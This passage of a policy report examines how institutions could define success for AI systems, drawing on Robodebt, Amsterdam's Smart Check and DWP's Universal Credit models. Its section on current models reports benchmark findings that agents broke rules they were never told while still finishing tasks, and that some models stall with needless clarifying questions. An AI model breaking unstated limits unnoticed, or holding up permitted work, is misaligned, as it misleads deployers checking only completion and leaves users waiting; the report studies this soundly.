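*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* extends the legal comparison, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that many rules have a core of clear meaning and vague edges, where judges have to settle what the rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* asked five language models to judge behaviour under 56 rules. Most leaned towards broad readings overall but read some rules narrowly, including one on being ethical and avoiding harm. If a deployer relied on a model to fill gaps in its rules as a judge does, the results would depend partly on which model it used.

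### Treating the objective as evidence

A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its operator wants, even where the operator's instructions are incomplete or wrong. Fixed rules like Robodebt's don't try to do anything, so it is more useful to ask whether a system that could infer intent would have avoided the harm.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, gave an early mathematical account of how a machine might do this. They treat the objective a designer writes as evidence about the true objective. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the setting they had in mind:

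P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the resulting behaviour in that setting is, by the true objective. The number β is higher for a more competent designer. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true objectives from the stated one.

In one example, Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and it later meets lava. Her objective doesn't mention lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. Suppose that under her true objective, driving through lava either is harmless or loses 100 points. Alice's test area had no lava, so the objective she wrote would have worked equally well there in both cases and isn't evidence for either. If the robot initially assigns the two cases equal probability, its expected loss from driving through lava is 50 points, and it will go around unless the shortcut saves more than that.

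This would help with situations that designers overlooked. If officials had tested averaging only on people with steady jobs, such a system would flag a casual worker's file as unlike the cases tested and pass it to a person. But staff would then have to read those files, and both Robodebt and HMRC's rollout were designed to need less time from skilled staff.

It would help much less where the objective was already wrong in the setting the designers had in mind. St George's compared its program's decisions with the selection panel's and was pleased with how closely they matched. A system that assumed the school was competent would conclude that the school wanted the panel's decisions, including their prejudice. The care-management score also ranked patients badly on the kind of data its developers had used, so such a system would treat their satisfaction with the score as evidence that they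 wanted to predict cost.

### What current models do with missing instructions

Language models can now infer a good deal of what people leave unsaid. *When Contextual Inference Fails (2026)* gave three models building instructions that left out details a listener could work out from context. The models chose the sensible reading between 89% and 98% of the time. They still leaned towards such readings when the speaker meant everything literally. That could be a problem in benefits law, where "fortnightly income" is meant literally.

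In practice, models often don't reliably meet requirements that are left unstated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied 60 requirements that a developer might forget to mention, across three tasks. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about bad weather, the figure was 22.9%. The exceptions that matter in welfare or healthcare are mostly conditional in this way. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and the more capable ones guessed better. But when the developer updated the model, performance was about twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones.

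More recent agents still have trouble with limits that nobody states. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models on 48 tasks, each with a full set of instructions and with versions that left something out or made it ambiguous:

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
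| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero came from a harsh test. Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules they hadn't been told, and deliberately gave them tools that could break those rules. A careful human might have broken some of the rules too. But agents that weren't told the rules finished just as many tasks as agents that were, so a deployer who checked only whether the work was done would have seen nothing wrong.

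An agent can also ask for clarification when its instructions are incomplete, but under three of the four software frameworks in the study, agents did so in only about one run in ten. Huang and colleagues estimated that if somebody had answered every question fully, the success rate would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when the rules were missing. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can carry on without knowing about a prohibition.

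Other tests have found that models ask too much or stop too soon. *LHAW* (2026) judged that GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models recognised that information was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

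Training can improve how models ask clarifying questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a test with 76 people, participants matched a reference image better while answering fewer questions. On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model that matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

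In these experiments, however, the user starts with a definite target. The simulated user has the full description, and the human participants had a picture to match. Boston's officials had nothing equivalent. They seem to have learned how much disruption mattered only when they met angry parents, if they learned it at all. Questions from an assistant could still have prompted them to think about it earlier, but the assistant could not have found out a preference they had not yet formed.

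In their published descriptions of how models should behave, AI companies also ask for more than literal obedience. OpenAI says that its Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and that when instructions conflict, its models should prioritise the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. They should also fill in missing details while limiting side effects. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic contrasts clear rules with cultivated judgement and hopes that the model will have the wisdom to behave well in all circumstances. Both documents show what the companies want, and Anthropic acknowledges that its model's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

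### When the deployer wants something unlawful

Robodebt is a difficult test for intent inference because the department's intent was unlawful. It wanted to raise debts from averages without first getting payroll records. A system that understood this intent perfectly would have helped the department do so, perhaps more efficiently.

The answer changes if the system serves the intent of someone other than its deployer. Parliament had tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, and a Cabinet committee had approved the scheme on a promise that it would not change how income was assessed. A system that put the spirit of either decision first should have refused to average income. It would need to rank the law above the agency that had bought the system, and OpenAI's three sources of instructions do not by themselves establish that ranking. The approach that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest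 fits Robodebt better than inferring the deployer's wishes, because the system would try to predict what a court would say.

But such a system might not have stopped the scheme. Its warning would have gone to the same officials who left out the lawyers' warning. It would also have depended on those officials for information, as the ombudsman did when he concluded that the scheme was lawful, and a language model with the same documents could easily have made the same mistake. It could have refused to calculate the debts, but an agency would take a serious risk by letting software halt a benefits programme whenever the software's reading of the law differed from its own.

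### When the deployer's aims conflict

One of Amsterdam's aims for Smart Check, to "avoid bias", contained a conflict within itself. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, but doing so would still have left honest non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch ones.

Suppose the city had instead wanted honest non-Dutch applicants to face the same 26% risk of a wrongful flag as honest Dutch ones. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 403 were not worth investigating, so the model could wrongly flag only 104. That is 10.4% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7% for Dutch applicants, so the model would be biased against the Dutch by the city's chosen measure.

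A system that inferred intent could calculate both figures and ask which the city preferred, which would be useful, especially to a deployer that had not noticed the conflict. But the city had noticed it, compared the options and picked one for a stated reason. Someone else could reasonably have picked the other, and the words "no bias" don't show which is right. OpenAI's ranking of instructions would not settle the choice either, because it covers conflicts between parties, and this conflict is within one party's aim.

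The people involved also disagreed about whether to use the model at all. The developers wanted to continue, the alderman wanted certainty that the model would not discriminate, and the Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, wanted no model. To infer "the city's" intent, a system would first have to decide which of them spoke for the city. The elected council settled the matter by siding with the alderman.

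The biggest cause of the Amsterdam pilot's failure was the difference in base rate between the training cases and real applicants. Even a perfect account of what the city wanted would have left this out. In Michael Jackson's terms, someone can know the requirement exactly and still have false domain assumptions. A good assistant might have asked whether the new applicants resembled the old cases, but the officials would have had to check a sample of applications to answer.

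## How success could be defined for AI inside institutions

Institutions can put off such checks for years if nobody has written down what a system must achieve. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs, found that the government's plan for digital services lacked overall measures of delivery. In November, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether technologies the police already use "are delivering the intended benefits". Engineers, lawyers and researchers have proposed ways to answer that question earlier.

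### Trials against the old process

An institution can test software the way medical researchers test a new treatment. It chooses an outcome it cares about, assigns cases at random to the software or the old process, and compares what happens to the people involved. Staff should not know which cases the software picked, since they may look harder at a claim it has flagged as risky. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the British legal campaign group Foxglove, describes staff working this way at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Caseworkers got a random mix of claims with high and low risk scores and never saw the scores.

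Whether a system counts as a success can depend on which outcome is measured. Since 2022, DWP has used a model to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. DWP found the model about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). But *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official, puts the model's direct savings at under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 alone, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

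A model can rank requests well and still save little, either because there is little fraud left to find or because it misses most of the fraud. DWP can't tell which explains the small savings, because it has no programme of random checks to measure advances fraud exactly. Its estimate of that fraud for 2024–25 runs from zero to £60 million.

Trials take time, during which some people get the worse process. They also measure only what their designers thought to measure. Robodebt, for example, would have looked successful in a trial that measured only the money recovered.

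### Looking for harm when nothing breaks

ISO 21448, a standard for car makers published in 2022, addresses the kind of failure Michael Jackson described. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning protection from dangers that arise even though no part has malfunctioned. For example, an automatic brake can work as designed and still stop the car for a shadow. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They change or restrict the function to address known hazards, and test in varied conditions to find unknown ones. They release it once they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

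Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that also covers staff and managers, which she sets out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who controls what, and ask how each control action could cause a loss. They then work out why somebody might take that action. For the action of stopping a Universal Credit payment, the method's four standard questions could give:

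- Not taken when needed: DWP keeps paying someone who is no longer entitled.
- Taken when harmful: DWP stops the payment of someone whose claim is correct.
- Taken at the wrong time: the payment stops before the claimant can reply.
- Continued too long: the payment stays off after the claimant has sent the evidence.

None of these requires a software fault. The analysis costs little compared with a failed launch, but it needs people who know the work well. It can also identify a danger without showing how common it is.

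An *assurance case* combines the results into a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long asked for similar documents. For a benefits model, the main claim might be that it sends fewer correct claimants for review than the current method does. A supporting claim might be that the test cases resemble real ones. Readers can then see which claims lack evidence.

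Writing a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Leveson similarly argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The obvious remedy is to pay somebody outside the project to attack the argument. DWP has promised something close to this. According to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, a senior official said that analysts who do not run the department's models would oversee the checks on those models.

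### Stopping rules

In large medical trials, an independent committee reviews the results as they come in and stops the trial if they cross a limit agreed beforehand. A deployer can do the same by writing down a measure, a limit, a date and the name of the person who must act.

Unless the rule is fixed early, managers who have spent a lot on a system can always find a reason to give it another six months, and critics can keep looking until they see a bad week. If a new system performs the same as the old one and analysts test for a difference five times as data accumulate, each time at the usual 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding one at least once.

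A good system must also be able to pass the rule. Amsterdam's alderman wanted certainty that Smart Check would not discriminate unintentionally, which no pilot can provide. A numerical limit is better, but chance still affects the result, since a system whose true performance is exactly at the limit will miss it in about half of all trials.

Chappidi and Singh mention a related proposal by Bhatt and Sargeant, *algorithmic resignation*, in which an organisation deliberately decommissions an algorithm under certain conditions. Chappidi and Singh's own list of reasons for abandoning AI includes being unable to run an evaluation or pilot. That would be a sensible reason to stop at the design stage, since a deployer that can't measure success has little basis for going ahead.

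### Contesting a result and refusing the system

Lawyers and human rights bodies often emphasise the right to contest a result. To use that right, people have to know that software affected them, see the facts it used, and reach somebody with the power to change the outcome. UK data protection law gives such protections for significant decisions that software makes alone, but they do little for someone whom a model selects for human review. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that gaps in the law will leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

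Formal rights can also be hard to use. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports failures of transparency and procedural fairness when claimants tried to dispute Universal Credit decisions. People can also only contest a harm they notice. A patient whom the care-management score passed over would not have known there was anything to appeal. A deployer should therefore treat successful challenges as a minimum count of its errors, and correct the same error for everyone else it affected.

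Affected people can also have a say earlier, when officials choose the target and decide what counts as harm. One example of the procedure, though not about AI, is the Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, which uses "co-production" with a steering group that includes disabled people. This takes months, and members with jobs or poor health need pay and support. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that organisations can use consultation to make a decision they have already taken look legitimate.

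A right to refuse, held by a group or by individuals, would prevent that. Had Amsterdam's Participation Council held a veto, Smart Check would have ended before its pilot. But a veto lets a small body block a policy that elected councillors may support, so it may be a fair compromise to let councillors overrule the body by public vote. An individual right to refuse is awkward in fraud work because anyone with something to hide would use it. The deployer could solve this by putting people who refuse the model into a pool for random checks, so that they could still be investigated.

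### Judging the whole deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can establish whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The cases in this report support their argument. For example, Smart Check's precision could have fallen sharply because the applicants were different, even if its error rates had stayed the same. The argument is weaker for a model that pursues aims of its own, since it could be dangerous in almost any deployment.

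Angelina Wang, with Kapoor, Narayanan and Solon Barocas, goes further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). *Predictive optimisation* means using machine learning to predict a person's future and deciding what happens to that person on the basis of the prediction. They examined eight such systems and found the same seven problems in each:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
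- The measured target differs from what the institution cares about.
- The training data differ from the cases in use.
- Some of people's futures can't be predicted well.
- Differences in performance between groups persist after technical fixes.
- People can't contest the decision properly.
- People change their behaviour to suit the model.

They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it. This burden is reasonable for a list of people predicted to shoot someone, but less clearly right for a model that looks for errors already in a benefit claim, because a reviewer can check whether the error is there. Predictions that officials make without software also have several of the same problems.

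*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's, which describes Robodebt well. It proposes jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. Systems would represent those values in enough detail to tell a lasting commitment from a passing preference. But this is a research programme rather than a procedure that a benefits office could follow next year, and somebody would still have to decide whose values prevail when claimants and taxpayers disagree.

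The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the risks. Even if safety depends on the deployment, the deployer may be unable to take responsibility for all of it. For example, a hospital that buys a score may know its patients well, but it can't test the score's target if the supplier won't say what the target is.

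### What the proposals would have caught

The table applies the proposals to four cases. "Before" means before full-scale use, so a limited trial counts as before.

| Proposal | Care-management score | ShotSpotter in Chicago | Smart Check | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial against the old process | Before, if it measured illness | Before, if a few districts went first | Before, as the pilot did | Before for wrong debts, but not for the legal problem |
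| Hazard analysis | Before | Before, but not the size of the problem | Before | Before |
| Assurance case with an outside critic | Before | Before | Before | Before, if the critic saw the legal advice |
| Stopping rule | Afterwards, if it tracked illness | Afterwards | During the pilot | Afterwards |
| Right to contest | Unlikely | Unlikely | Afterwards | Afterwards, as it did |
| A say for affected people | Possibly before | Before for overpolicing, but not for slower 911 responses | Before, as the Participation Council did | Before |

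The table makes methods people can carry out at a desk look better than they are, because a hazard is easy to find when you already know what it was. An analyst without that knowledge would have had dozens of possible problems with the care-management score to consider, and might have ranked this one low.

Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. Robodebt has "before" in four rows of the table, but officials went ahead with the launch despite having the crucial warning. Claimants' lawsuits helped end Robodebt because a court could compel the department to answer, even though the right to contest looks weak in the table.

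### The Universal Credit test

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) now has a chance to define success before it commits to an AI model. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing a model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

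On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, with outcomes for different groups. DWP replied on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply gave none of the figures requested and did not mention a test. The two statements are compatible, since DWP says these reviews are not fraud investigations, but the reply could easily have left the MP with the wrong impression.

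The reviews belong to a programme called Targeted Case Review, which began in 2022. The figures in its first three rows come from DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), and the last two follow by division:

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
| Claims found incorrect | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Estimated savings | £37m | £230m | £901m |
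| Savings per review | £1,530 | £1,140 | £980 |
| Savings per incorrect claim | £4,850 | £4,770 | £4,800 |

As the programme grew, reviewers found errors less often, but each incorrect claim remained worth about the same. In 2024–25 they found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed, below both the 24% DWP had expected and the 24% it found in a random sample of claims for its annual fraud statistics. DWP told the National Audit Office that the reviews and the random sample are hard to compare, because the sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. That is a fair point, but it leaves open whether the current selection is better than random selection. If it isn't, a new model could improve on it and still do no better than chance.

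DWP's main measure of success is money saved, which it calculates by adding the past overpayments that reviewers find to the future overpayments they prevent. The future amount depends on an assumption about how long each overpayment would have lasted. For an overpayment of £40 a week, assuming 100 weeks instead of 50 doubles the estimated future saving from £2,000 to £4,000 without making anybody's benefit more accurate.

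Measuring success by savings also leaves out people who are paid too little. Reviewers count an underpaid claim as incorrect, but correcting it saves nothing. If the developers train the model to predict savings, it will pass over underpaid claimants. Yet Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews are meant to make sure people get the correct amount. Across all benefits, officials' mistakes led to underpayments of £1.2 billion in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Claimants lost a further £3.7 billion through their own mistakes.

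The harm caused by the review itself is missing too. *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) reports one woman's account of repeated reviews, which DWP carried out despite knowing her history of suicidal thoughts. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants. These sources can identify kinds of harm but can't show how common they are. A model could make repeat reviews more common, because whatever made a correct claim look risky this year will probably still be there next year.

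### A definition for the Universal Credit model

A sound definition would set out at least the following, and DWP would publish it before looking at the results:

| Part | What it could say |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Claimants get the amount the law gives them. A pound too little counts as much as a pound too much. |
| Comparison | The model competes with the current selection and with random selection. Reviewers don't know which method chose a claim. |
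| Assumptions | Reviewers' findings are correct, which a second reviewer checks on a sample. Claims in the test resemble the rest. |
| Limits on harm | There is a maximum share of correct claimants who lose a payment, and a maximum number of reviews per person. Both apply to each group separately. |
| Stopping rule | An official outside the project ends the test if the model breaks a limit or fails to beat both rivals by a set date. |
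| Correction | Letters tell people that software helped choose their claim. Payments continue while they reply. Overturned decisions count against the model. |
| Say | Claimants help set the limits, and DWP answers their objections in public. |

The limits for separate groups would be the hardest part to apply. When DWP assessed its advances model, it had enough data to check only age among the nine characteristics that equality law protects. It found that the model referred too many older claimants and too many people who were not UK nationals, but judged it reasonable to keep using the model. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that DWP's analyses of this model and several pilot tools also found disparities by relationship status and reported illness. For the new test, DWP could ask participants to volunteer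 the missing information, which it would keep separate from their claims.

Sir Peter Schofield told MPs that publishing too much about the models could help fraudsters. That is true of details about what raises a score, but a fraudster learns almost nothing from a stopping rule or a table of error rates. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, told Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that government is "doomed to fail in this area" without public trust.

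### Cost, delay and the human standard

Cost is a poor objection in this case, because most of the reviews needed would happen anyway. DWP would need about 1,680 reviews for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of incorrect claims from 20% to 24%, at the usual 5% significance level. Three methods would take about 5,000 reviews, roughly what the programme completed every two days in 2024–25. Detecting the same rise within a group that makes up 5% of claimants would take about 100,000, or 11% of that year's reviews. MPs have reported that DWP plans to spend £300–400 million a year on the programme, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). The objection is much stronger for a small city with a few thousand applicants, as Amsterdam's inconclusive results on bias showed.

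If the model did raise the share from 20% to 24%, and the extra errors were worth the average £4,800, DWP would save about £177 million more a year, so waiting three months would cost about £44 million. But DWP won't know whether the gain exists until it has run the trial. Schofield told MPs that the reviews had initially returned £7 for every £1 spent, then corrected himself to say that DWP had expected that return.

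Defining success in writing doesn't resolve conflicts between reasonable aims. The Treasury wants savings, and claimants who have done nothing wrong want to be left alone. Officials could combine the two aims in a single score, but then a large enough saving would excuse any amount of harm. Setting limits on harm first and looking for savings within them would at least make the trade-off visible. Ministers would still have to choose the limits, and a minister who cared mainly about savings could set them so loosely that they never applied.

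Defenders of these systems often object that human officials would fail the same tests, and many would. In 2025–26, official error led to £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments, together about 0.7% of spending on benefits and the State Pension. This figure depends on how errors are classified. The National Audit Office objects that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts some errors about claimants' other benefits as claimant error, although DWP has the correct information in its own records.

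The objection justifies comparing the software's accuracy with that of the officials it would replace rather than with perfection, but it doesn't justify excusing either from the law or leaving the old process unexamined. The three-way trial would test both the software and the current selection. If the current selection proved worse than random, DWP should stop using that too.
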